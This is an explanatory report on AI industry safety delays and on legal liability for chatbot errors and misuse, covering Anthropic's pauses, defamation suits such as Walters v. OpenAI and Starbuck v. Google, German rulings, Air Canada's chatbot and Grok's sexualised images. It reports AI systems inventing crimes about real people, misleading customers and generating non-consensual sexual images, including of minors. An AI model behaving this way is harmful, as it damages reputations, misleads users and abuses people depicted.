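Competition does not always make companies rush. The leading models were closely matched that autumn, yet in September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in two evaluations. Earlier that month, Sam Altman had confirmed that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because concerns about AI safety made it a bad time to do so. This comes from a Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times as *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026).

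The main news in that report, however, was that Anthropic was considering launching a new model before its initial public offering (IPO) to counter OpenAI's momentum, according to three unnamed sources. GPT-6 Astra had come out on 3 September and already accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by the payments company Ramp, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable. The timing was awkward because Dario Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down only a week before.

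The report is reasonable evidence that a rival's success influenced when Anthropic wanted to launch, but it does not mention any plan to shorten testing. One of the sources said the company was still evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision, and Anthropic declined to comment. A company can launch earlier by working longer hours or dropping a feature, so wanting an earlier launch does not by itself show that Anthropic would have accepted less testing.

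On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced several delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The essay describes three separate decisions, and news organisations correctly reported different ones. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported for the Associated Press that Amodei had delayed the training of the next model. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported for CNN that he had delayed the general release of new models.

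| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | Amodei's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model (the first and longest phase of training) | At least six weeks, from November to January | To protect the model's parameters better and improve its alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers were not good enough for more capable models |
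| Full use of a frontier model by its own staff | While testing continued | To strengthen monitoring and controls |

StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), quotes the passage on pretraining in full. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the passage on the other two delays, but its summary mistakenly applies the six weeks, which cover only pretraining, to the public release.

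The pause in releases is the most relevant of the three to the race argument. Anthropic found that a safeguard was below its standard and held back some models it could have sold, while competitors were selling theirs. Delaying pretraining does not add time to test a finished model, though it leaves time to prepare better tests and safeguards for the next one.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called the company's six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thought the delay mattered much less. It estimated that the pause would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though it suspected this was slightly too low (Lifland,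 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments while they wait, and use what they learn once training starts.

The two assessments are compatible, since a company can lose customers during a six-week delay even if the technology barely slows down. But the estimate suggests that Anthropic gave up less than the six weeks imply. Amodei also committed the company to try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Lifland thought this commitment would matter more if Anthropic kept to it as progress accelerated.

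Outsiders can't yet confirm that the pretraining delay was a sacrifice. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have used its computers for later training anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle if such a public claim were false. Outside evaluators, including some from METR, now work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. CyberScoop reports that Amodei presented this access as part of the same effort. The evaluators could check whether Anthropic had scheduled a training run for November.

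Anthropic therefore paused voluntarily nine months after it had dropped its promise to do so. This counts against the view that competition makes it impossible for one company to delay alone. The promise still mattered, because a rival deciding whether to hold back its own model can rely more on a public commitment than on Anthropic's willingness to pause again.

### Competitive and reputational pressure

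Competitive pressure comes from the risk of losing customers, staff or investors to a competitor. In Mills (2026), *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, industry insiders and critics argue that Anthropic and OpenAI must keep producing better models to justify their valuations. Reputational pressure comes from what people will think of the company, and can encourage it to launch early to avoid looking slow or to delay to avoid looking careless.

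Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8% on 8 February 2023, reducing the company's value by about $100 billion, when Reuters drew attention to Bard's error about the telescope. Investors may have been reacting to the error, which would have given Google a reason to check its products more carefully. But they may have sold because Google seemed to be falling behind, which would have been a reason to move faster. Microsoft had presented the new Bing the day before, and Google's event in Paris on the 8th offered little in reply. The share price alone cannot show which concern mattered more. Google opened Bard six weeks later, quickly but with a waiting list and the label "experiment", which would have been a sensible response to both.

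Anthropic's shares, by contrast, rose by roughly 7% when the market opened on the day of Amodei's essay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have thought that a careful company was less likely to have an expensive accident or face harsh regulation. They may also have been responding to weekend rumours, noted by Nolan, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which an investor could take as a sign of a very capable model. The opening price on one day shows little more than that a company can announce a delay without its shares falling immediately.

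Amodei's strategy of raising standards across the industry, which he calls the "Race to the Top", relies partly on reputation. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few people have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In terms of the table, rushing then has a disadvantage, because good researchers go elsewhere. Amodei acknowledges that commercial competition can still drive a race to the bottom, and that a company at the front speeds up the whole field. The recruitment example is his own account of his company's influence, but it is plausible because the same few companies compete for a small number of experts.

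A company's reputation depends on what people notice. A job candidate can see that a company has published a safety policy, and a journalist can find a false claim in an advertisement, but neither can easily tell that a company ran only half of its planned tests. Reputational pressure is therefore likely to prevent obvious errors more effectively than rare ones that would take weeks to find. When time is short, it may even lead companies to move testers away from looking for the rare ones.

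### What records of testing would show

Much of the evidence that companies have shortened their testing comes from anonymous employees. They often have good reasons for anonymity, including confidentiality agreements and the risk of losing their jobs, and a careful reporter will have confirmed where they work. When several of them independently give the same figure, it is probably about right. But people who are unhappy about a launch have more reason to call a newspaper than people who think it went well. Eight testers can say they felt rushed without knowing what another team tested or whether the company moved the launch date because of a rival. Readers also can't check a company's assurance that it tested enough.

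Determining whether testing has become shorter requires knowing when testers received the model, which tests they planned, which they finished and how much the model changed afterwards. Dates alone would be misleading. Twenty people working 40 hours each can do 800 hours of testing in one week, while four people working the same weekly hours would need five weeks. But the larger team may still miss faults that appear only after someone has studied a model for a month.

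Recording when testers found each serious fault would therefore help. Suppose they found 40 serious faults during long testing periods in the past: 28 in the first week, 8 in the second and 4 later. If the company had stopped after one week, it would have missed 12, or 30%. If automated tests now find 38 out of 40 in the first week, a short testing period is much easier to defend. A company already has most of the information for this calculation, and could publish the totals without describing the faults.

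To show that competition shortened testing, an investigator would need the original schedule and every later change to it. The investigator could compare launches that closely followed a rival's announcement with launches that did not, allowing for how new each model was. A single launch could also provide evidence. If a company planned four weeks of tests, learned that a rival would launch in ten days, and cut the plan to one week by the next day, it would be fairly clear that competition was the cause. The evaluators working inside Anthropic might be able to look for changes like this if they have access to launch schedules as well as models.

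## Who is liable when a model states falsehoods

A company has more reason to test a model properly if it expects to pay for the errors it misses, but it is still unclear whether companies will have to pay. Many of the early lawsuits concern defamation (communicating a false statement that damages someone's reputation), because chatbots sometimes generate false claims that real people committed crimes. The developer won the first American defamation case against a chatbot developer, but partly for reasons that may not apply in later cases.

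### The invented embezzlement in Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, editor of the gun news site AmmoLand.com, was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, against Washington state's attorney general. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the full complaint. According to AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), ChatGPT replied that it could not read documents online, but after two more attempts it produced a summary. In this version, the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money.

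The real lawsuit made no such accusation. Riehl already had the complaint and a press release about it, and within an hour and a half he realized that ChatGPT was wrong. Walters still sued OpenAI. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Georgia Superior Court ruled for the company without a trial, on three grounds that were each sufficient on their own. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* sets them out in detail.

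Cason held that the output was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it as fact. This was partly because of OpenAI's general warnings, but Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT produced fabricated answers, and it had just responded that it could not open the document it then summarised. A user who had seen only the warning under the text box would have had much less reason to doubt the output.

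OpenAI had argued that warnings throughout its website meant no reasonable person could read the output as fact. AEI compares this to the preacher Jerry Falwell's failed libel claim against *Hustler* magazine over an obviously absurd parody. The comparison overstates the effect of the warnings, because people often use ChatGPT to find out what happened, which nobody reads a parody to do.

The warnings also did not stop Riehl from asking again. According to the lawyer Yaron Dori, the court cited expert evidence that Riehl had contributed to the false output by the way he prompted ChatGPT and by choosing to ignore its warnings about its limits. Walters was protected because Riehl knew the lawsuit and checked the output.

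Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault. He needed to prove at least negligence, meaning that OpenAI had taken less care than a reasonable publisher would. He offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done, and he did not challenge testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was.

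Finally, Walters admitted that the output had done him no harm. He could not get punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the victim, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

| Ground for dismissal | Part played by the warnings | Part played by this reader | What might change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in Riehl's position would take the output as fact | Large | Large | A reader who saw no clear warning and had no reason for doubt |
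| OpenAI was not at fault | Some, since Cason counted them as part of its care | None | Evidence of a precaution OpenAI neglected, or an earlier complaint |
| Walters suffered no harm | None | Indirect, because Riehl did not believe the claim | Lost work or customers, or a newspaper that repeats the claim |

A reader who believed ChatGPT would therefore not have won the case for Walters. He would still have needed to prove fault and harm.

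### Whether releasing the model was itself negligent

Walters's main argument about fault was that OpenAI should not have released ChatGPT at all. His lawyer said that a prudent person would not release a system that "makes up random false statements about others", ABA Journal reports. Walters also tried to use the warnings against OpenAI, saying in a filing quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* that it was hard to imagine a defendant showing more awareness that it was circulating false information.

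Cason rejected both points. She held that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes, and that Walters's rule would have made OpenAI liable for every false statement no matter how careful it had been.

She was right that negligence has to mean more than this, but a better-prepared plaintiff might still succeed under the ruling. Suppose a developer could have a second program look for a source whenever an answer accuses a named person of a crime, and withhold the answer if it found none. If the check cost little to run and other developers already used it, a court could find the developer negligent for omitting it without making the developer liable for every error. But Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, sees a problem with measuring care by industry practice: OpenAI is so dominant that it largely sets the standard it must meet,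 while smaller companies may struggle to keep up.

The malice standard gives developers even more protection, because their errors are scattered. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million answers about public figures in a year, and one in 10,000 contains an invented crime. The developer can be almost certain that about 1,000 answers contain one, but it doesn't know which. Under the reasoning in *Walters*, it would not have acted with actual malice in any of these cases, because the plaintiff must show that someone at the company had reason to think the particular output was false. A complaint changes this, because the company then knows of at least one falsehood and whom it concerns.

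### Readers who believe the chatbot

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over an invented accusation that it says its customers believed, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. Former customers had told its sales staff that they cancelled their contracts after Google searches indicated that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The state had never sued the company. If Wolf River can prove that readers took the output as fact and that it suffered a loss as a result, it has what Walters lacked. It still has to prove fault, but negligence would be enough if the court does not treat it as a public figure.

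A newspaper that repeats a chatbot's made-up claim would also be easier to sue than the chatbot's developer. AEI thinks this is good policy because it gives developers a reason to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists a reason to check what chatbots tell them. That makes sense for journalists, but it does little for Wolf River, whose customers each read the claim privately, with no journalist involved, and took their business elsewhere.

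The reasoning about readers may also weaken over time. Inforrm, a British media law blog, suggests that as people come to trust AI more, courts will find it harder to assume that a reasonable user doubts what it tells them. Developers are working to increase that trust. In England, the blog adds, a claim like Walters's would face another obstacle, because the law requires serious harm to reputation and a statement read by one person who doesn't believe it is unlikely to cause any.

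### Starbuck's cases against Meta and Google

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has sued two developers, including Meta. His complaint in *Starbuck v Meta* (Starbuck, 2025) alleged that Meta's AI had told people he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and was arrested for it. No court ruled on the claim because Meta settled in August 2025, taking him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI.

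Two months later he sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements, including claims that he had assaulted women, abused a fictitious ex-wife and shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of the statements is true. On 24 July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case, in a ruling that Claims Journal (2026) said would certainly not be the last on such questions.

Google had relied heavily on *Walters*, but Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, held that it was of little help at this stage. Cason had ruled in *Walters* after both sides had gathered evidence, so she knew which warnings Riehl had seen. Adams did not know what Google's warnings said, how prominent they were or who had seen them, and she left their effect for later. She also noted that Delaware law does not require proof that anyone believed the statement, only that someone received it and would understand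 it as defamatory.

Starbuck's best argument is that he had already complained to Google. In December 2023 he posted about false statements by its earlier chatbot, Bard, tagging the company and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. She later wrote that she had tried and failed to help, and had resigned. His letters of 31 July and 12 August 2025 reached Google's legal department before the models produced any of the 22 statements. If the letters identified the same falsehoods and the responsible staff could have acted but did nothing, that would be evidence of actual malice. But Adams had not seen the letters, and Starbuck will have to meet the demanding standard of proving malice by "clear and convincing evidence".

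Starbuck's weakest evidence comes from the chatbot itself. According to him, Google's AI generated statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. Google replied that he could not claim the AI constantly makes things up and then rely on its output as evidence. Adams accepted the allegations for now, because a Delaware court considering dismissal decides only whether a claim could possibly succeed. Google is probably right that the chatbot's statements have little value as evidence, since a language model can make up an exact number of users as easily as a plausible birthday. Google's own records would be far better evidence of who received what.

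The ruling does not establish that Google defamed anyone. Google assumed only for the purposes of its motion that an AI's output can be defamatory, so it may still dispute that later.

### German courts and the search engine's own words

In January 2026 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, linked two related Munich publishers to scams and "subscription traps" after confusing them with other companies. On 28 May Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

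Google argued that it was merely displaying other people's information, as a search engine does, and so was liable only if it ignored an obvious violation. The court disagreed because the AI had written a self-contained text in its own words. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), the text included conclusions that appeared in none of its sources, as well as advice to be extremely cautious with the publisher.

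Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. A similar defence succeeded in Georgia, but the Munich judges found that readers had no indication that the text was unreliable (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). In June Google said it would appeal.

Differences in the facts and in what the plaintiffs asked for help explain the two results. Walters sued over one conversation with a sceptical journalist, while the Munich text was available to anyone who searched for the publisher, and Google's search box suggested adding the word "scam". The publishers sought an order to stop the false claims, which a German court can grant without finding that the company was careless. They therefore did not have to show what a reasonable developer would have done. They also did not have to prove how much money they had lost, because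 this order awarded no damages.

Their experience also shows why a duty to respond to complaints matters. Their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google answered the same day that it could not process a complaint sent to that address and pointed them to an online form. They used the form. A similar summary appeared on 10 February, and Google asked for more information on 24 February. Google later told the court that the text had since changed and that the matter was over. The court held that the risk remained because a model whose workings nobody can fully inspect might generate the claim again.

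*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the patent law firm Grünecker, suggests that the judgment's treatment of complaints may matter more to search engines than the question of whose words the summary contains. Once someone complains, Google may have to compare the summary with its sources, even if the error is not obvious. That seems a reasonable burden because, although Google can't check every summary in advance, comparing one with a few linked pages takes minutes.

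Grünecker prefers the approach of the Regional Court Berlin II, which ruled for Google four days after the Munich judgment. A perfume brand had objected to AI Overviews that named cheaper imitations. The Berlin court held that users would see the overviews as summaries of other websites and not as Google's own advertising. The firm argues that holding Google responsible for every generated sentence would encourage it to suppress too much. But the Berlin court was deciding whether Google had used a trademark to sell something, and the summaries in that case largely matched the search results below them. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on liability for a summary that describes a made-up scandal.

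In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court had reached a result similar to Munich's in a case against Elon Musk's company xAI. It issued an interim order against the chatbot Grok's false statement that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money.

### The senator's complaint about Gemma

Google responded much faster when the complaint came from a US senator. On 30 October 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wrote to its chief executive about Gemma, a small model whose weights Google publishes. Asked whether Blackburn had ever been accused of rape, Gemma made up an accusation by a state trooper. It placed the accusation during a 1987 campaign for the state senate, although Blackburn did not run for that office until 1998, and supplied links that did not support the claim.

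By the start of November, Google had removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where anyone with a Google account could try it. The company said it had built Gemma for developers and never intended it as a consumer tool for factual questions, but had seen reports of non-developers using it that way. Meta had made a similar complaint about how the public used Galactica.

As with Galactica, people who had downloaded Gemma kept their copies, and developers could still use it through Google's API. Google also loses far less by closing a page meant for developers than by switching off a feature of its search engine, so the contrast with the Munich publishers is less damning than it appears. Still, Blackburn got a response within days and did not have to go to court.

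### Businesses and lawyers who pass on a chatbot's errors

A business may be liable for what its chatbot tells customers. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. But the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, as a page linked in the chatbot's answer explained.

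Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a small claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Blanchard and colleagues cite the decision as evidence that disclosure gives organisations only limited protection. The correct information elsewhere on Air Canada's website did not excuse the chatbot's wrong answer, because Moffatt had no reason to think that one part of the site was more accurate than another. Google's links similarly did not excuse its summary in the Munich case.

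The tribunal still asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care, as Cason did in Georgia. But carelessness is easier to show when a chatbot has a narrow purpose. Air Canada could have compared its chatbot's answers with its own fare rules, whereas OpenAI can't check everything ChatGPT might generate about anybody. A business that adapts a general model to answer questions about its refunds is therefore often better able to catch errors than the company that trained the model.

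Courts have been stricter still with lawyers. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Courts in several countries have since punished other lawyers. Blanchard and colleagues note that judges treat these filings as lawyers' failure to check their work, not as excusable faults in a tool. A reliability warning makes the lawyer's position worse, because it shows that the lawyer knew, or should have known, that the citations needed checking.

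The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material that an AI invented. It had passed 500 cases by November 2025, and he was adding several a day. Many of the cases involve people who represented themselves, and some ended with only a rebuke, so the total is not a count of lawyers whom courts have punished. The database also leaves out invented material that nobody noticed.

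This rule protects courts quite well, because lawyers are trained to look up cases and their opponents have good reason to do the same. It would be much harsher on a member of the public who asked a chatbot for a tax deadline.

### Disclaimers in the terms of use

OpenAI's terms of service, which AEI quotes, warn users not to rely on output as "a sole source of truth or factual information". The 2025 version for users outside Europe also supplied the service "as is" and capped OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, and someone on the free version $100, however large the loss.

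Microsoft went further in the October 2025 terms for the consumer version of its Copilot assistant, which said that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only." After journalists noticed the line in spring 2026, Microsoft called it outdated and said the company would change it.

Neither company advertises its product this way. OpenAI promotes GPT-6.2 Astra as producing professional work that meets industry standards. Microsoft's 2024 Super Bowl commercial showed people asking Copilot to write code for a game and to quiz them on organic chemistry. A student preparing for an exam needs the quiz answers to be right. The terms may still be honest, since a useful product can make mistakes. But a user who took "entertainment purposes only" literally could not use Copilot for most of what the commercial suggests, and Microsoft presumably did not expect users to read the phrase that way.

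A contract normally limits only the rights of people who agreed to it. Walters had not agreed to OpenAI's terms when Riehl opened ChatGPT, but they still counted against him because Cason treated them as one of the warnings that kept the output from sounding like fact. A disclaimer can therefore weaken the claim of someone who never saw it. The Munich court's approach avoids this because it depends on what the text would convey to an average reader of the search page.

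### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, a developer will not be able to rely on such terms against people injured by a defective product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date. It explicitly counts software as a product, including AI systems and software accessed over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software only if the supplier offers it outside any commercial activity, so a company that publishes a model's weights as part of its business is not exempt.

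An injured person must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, given its foreseeable use. According to the directive's preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Claimants also get help with evidence, which Walters badly lacked. A court can order the company to disclose relevant documents. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or that it caused the damage, the court can presume either one once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

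The directive bars companies from limiting or excluding this liability by contract, so a $100 cap would not limit a seriously injured patient's claim under it. But the directive covers only some kinds of loss.

| What a false answer or a faulty agent leads to | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A patient takes a wrong dose and suffers an injury | Yes, if the court finds the software defective |
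| A user suffers psychological harm that a doctor can recognise | Yes, on the same condition |
| An agent deletes someone's family photographs | Yes, on the same condition |
| An agent deletes records used only for business | No |
| A taxpayer misses a deadline and pays a penalty | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A chatbot invents a crime and damages someone's reputation | No, unless it also causes harm of a kind listed above |

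Most of the harms in the lawsuits so far fall outside the directive. Walters, Starbuck and the Munich publishers would still have to rely on defamation law or something similar, and Moffatt on the law about misleading customers. Where the directive does not apply, national law also decides whether a disclaimer in the terms of use is valid.

Even the patient with the wrong dose faces a difficulty, because the directive covers software but its preamble excludes information as such, for example the contents of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a painful reaction. The court held, under the old directive, that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

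A developer could argue that a chatbot's wrong dose is also just information. The patient could answer that the newspaper only printed a columnist's mistake, whereas the chatbot's software produced the mistake itself. The patient seems to have the better argument, since a program sold to answer questions has no other function that could be defective. But no court has yet decided this under the new rules, so a developer can't be sure whether the directive makes it liable for a dangerous answer.

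## Who is responsible when a model is misused

When someone misuses a model, the developer can argue that this person caused the harm. Elon Musk made this argument about sexual images that his company's chatbot produced, and OpenAI made it about a teenager's death. The argument is harder to make when a chatbot makes up a crime, because the person who asked the question has usually done nothing wrong.

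### The user, the developer or both

The case for blaming the user is that the user chooses what to do with the model. Someone who asks a chatbot for a fake court judgment knows what it is for, while the developer doesn't. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that when a person freely and deliberately does harm, we normally treat that act as the cause, even if someone else supplied the means. For example, we jail a poisoner but not the chemist who supplied the poison. Blaming the developer would also hurt other users, because a company held responsible for every forger will refuse many legitimate requests from law students. LeCun assumed something similar when he accused Galactica's visitors of "casually misusing" it.

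One argument for holding the developer responsible is that it makes a single decision that applies to every user, whereas a million users make separate decisions, some of which will be bad whatever the law is. The developer has also seen the test results and the logs, so it knows much better than any user what people are likely to try. And many of the people who misuse a model are anonymous, have no money or are minors, so a victim who can sue only the user often has no practical way to get compensation.

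These arguments are compatible. A burglar is fully guilty even if the landlord never mended the lock, and the landlord may still owe the tenant something. On the view that responsibility is shared, each party answers for the harm according to what it knew, what it could control and how difficult or expensive prevention would have been. This seems right to most people in the landlord's case, but it is vague until somebody explains how to weigh the three factors.

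### Foreseeable misuse and the cheapest avoider

Manufacturers can't escape liability just by showing that a customer misused a product. They must allow for misuse that a careful company would have expected, such as people standing on chairs. In *Moran v. Fabergé* (1975), a teenager in Maryland poured cologne on a burning candle to scent it, and the flames injured her friend. The bottle carried no warning. The state's highest court held that Fabergé could be liable if it was foreseeable that cologne would end up near a flame, even if this particular use was not.

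But manufacturers don't have to prepare for every conceivable abuse, and courts are more reluctant to blame them for deliberate crimes. A 2005 federal law protects American gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns.

*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) is closer to the chatbot cases. Snapchat had a filter that displayed how fast the user was moving, and many young people believed the app would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour. Three young men died in a crash at more than 110. Snap had told users not to use the app while driving, but a federal appeals court still let the parents' lawsuit go ahead. The court reasoned that the parents were suing over Snap's own design, not over anything a user had posted. It did not decide whether Snap was at fault.

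Foreseeability identifies the harms a developer should have considered, but not who should have dealt with them. Guido Calabresi, a law professor, proposed a test for that in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). To minimise the total cost of accidents and their prevention, he argued, the law should make whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply pay for it. That party will then take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, without a judge having to compare the two costs.

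Suppose some clinics carelessly use a general chatbot to set drug doses, against the developer's rules, and the errors do $5 million of harm a year (all figures here are invented). The clinics could prevent 95% of the harm by looking up every dose in a drug database, at a cost of $0.5 million. The developer could prevent 70% by blocking questions about doses, at a cost of $2 million, including the nuisance to people who ask for good reasons.

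In a malicious case, people use an image generator to make sexual pictures of their colleagues, causing $20 million of harm. Prosecuting them costs $0.5 million and deters 30% of the harm. A filter prevents 90% of the harm and costs $3 million, including the lost value of the harmless pictures it blocks. The table gives the total cost of prevention and remaining harm, and its last row assumes that the two precautions work independently.

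| Who acts | Careless dosing | Malicious images |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $5.0 million | $20.0 million |
| Users only | $0.75 million | $14.5 million |
| Developer only | $3.5 million | $5.0 million |
| Both | $2.6 million | $4.9 million |

The developer could have foreseen both kinds of misuse, so foreseeability alone doesn't separate them. Calabresi's test does, because it places liability on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. The clinics should pay for careless dosing, since they have the patient's notes and professional training, and a block would mostly annoy pharmacists. With the images, a rule about who pays is only useful if it changes what people do, and in this example the filter changes much more than the threat of prosecution. That supports making the developer liable, even though the user is also to blame and could have avoided the harm by not undressing a colleague.

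The answers depend heavily on the facts. If the careless user is a parent with a feverish child at two in the morning, checking is harder, and the developer may be able to prevent the harm more easily. The test also requires putting a value on the humiliation of finding such a picture of yourself, which is partly a moral judgment.

### Grok's sexual images

Musk's AI company, xAI, owns the social network X and makes the chatbot Grok, which has its own account there. xAI launched a feature for editing images with Grok on 29 December 2025, according to PPC Land (2026). Users could ask Grok to alter a photograph of a real person, and it would post the result publicly. On 2 January, a woman in South Carolina posted a picture of herself fully clothed, and the next day she found that Grok had altered it to show her in a revealing bikini, according to Hendrix (2026).

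Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that interest in Grok's images surged on 31 December, when Musk shared one of himself in a bikini. Between then and 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine days. Many users had it undress women and children in images or pose them sexually.

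Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual, using different definitions.

| Who counted | What they examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, a research group | More than 20,000 images | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| *The New York Times* | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit | A random sample of 20,000 from late December to early January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |

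The *Times* used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The share it found corresponds to 1.8 million images. CCDH also used AI to help classify its sample. It counted 12,995 sexualised images and scaled that up to about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The results agree better than they seem to, because in AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), 81% of the people in minimal clothing presented as women, which is about 43% of all the images and close to the *Times* figure.

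The number for children is much less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated more than 23,000 overall. Sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and software is poor at judging whether someone is 17 or 19. CCDH also counted people in swimwear as "sexualised", so some of the images may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. None of the three counts measured consent. Even without an exact total, we can conclude that there were a great many victims.

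X's safety account announced at the start of January that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Under a post that likened criticism of Grok to "blaming a pen for writing something bad", Musk wrote that such people "will suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", as quoted in Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*.

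The comparison with a pen is poor because a pen doesn't draw and publish the picture itself. The promise of consequences also covered less than it appeared to. American law makes it a crime to publish fake "intimate" images of someone without their consent, but *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* notes that lawyers typically take "intimate" to mean nude, so nobody would face consequences for many of the bikini pictures.

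xAI has pursued some users. In July 2026 it sued a man in South Carolina whom police had arrested over alleged sexual abuse of minors, accusing him of a scheme to "weaponize" its tool. It also said that during 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation, leading to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports. Some investigations will still be running and some reports will concern the same person, but punishing users is evidently slow and catches few of them.

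Changing Grok was much faster. On 8 January X restricted image creation to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. Requiring payment made users easier to trace, but it also meant X was charging for a tool that people were using to undress strangers in images. About a week later X blocked all users from asking Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothes. Conger and colleagues found that the account then stopped responding to most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app or website.

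These changes strongly support the argument from control. Within days, xAI did what no number of prosecutions would have done, and it could have done so before launch. Even on the lower estimate, Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. But the fixes were incomplete. Reuters later found that Grok still made sexualised images when users explicitly said the subject had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images that were still on the platform.

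### What courts and regulators have decided about Grok

The Amsterdam District Court went furthest when it ordered X and xAI on 26 March 2026 to stop generating and distributing sexual images of people in the Netherlands without their consent. X and xAI answered that their terms of service prohibited such images and that they had already taken steps, according to Malay Mail (2026). The Record reports that the judge accepted that X had done some work, but thought the evidence did not show clearly whether the changes worked. Each of three companies faces a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, and X may not offer Grok in the Netherlands until they comply.

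The anti-abuse centre Offlimits (2026), which brought the case and won, reads this as a worldwide ban on the feature, because Grok doesn't check where the people in a photograph live. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, instead describes an order about people residing in the Netherlands. The ruling is preliminary, but the judge ordered the companies themselves not to generate the images, which would make little sense if only the users generated them.

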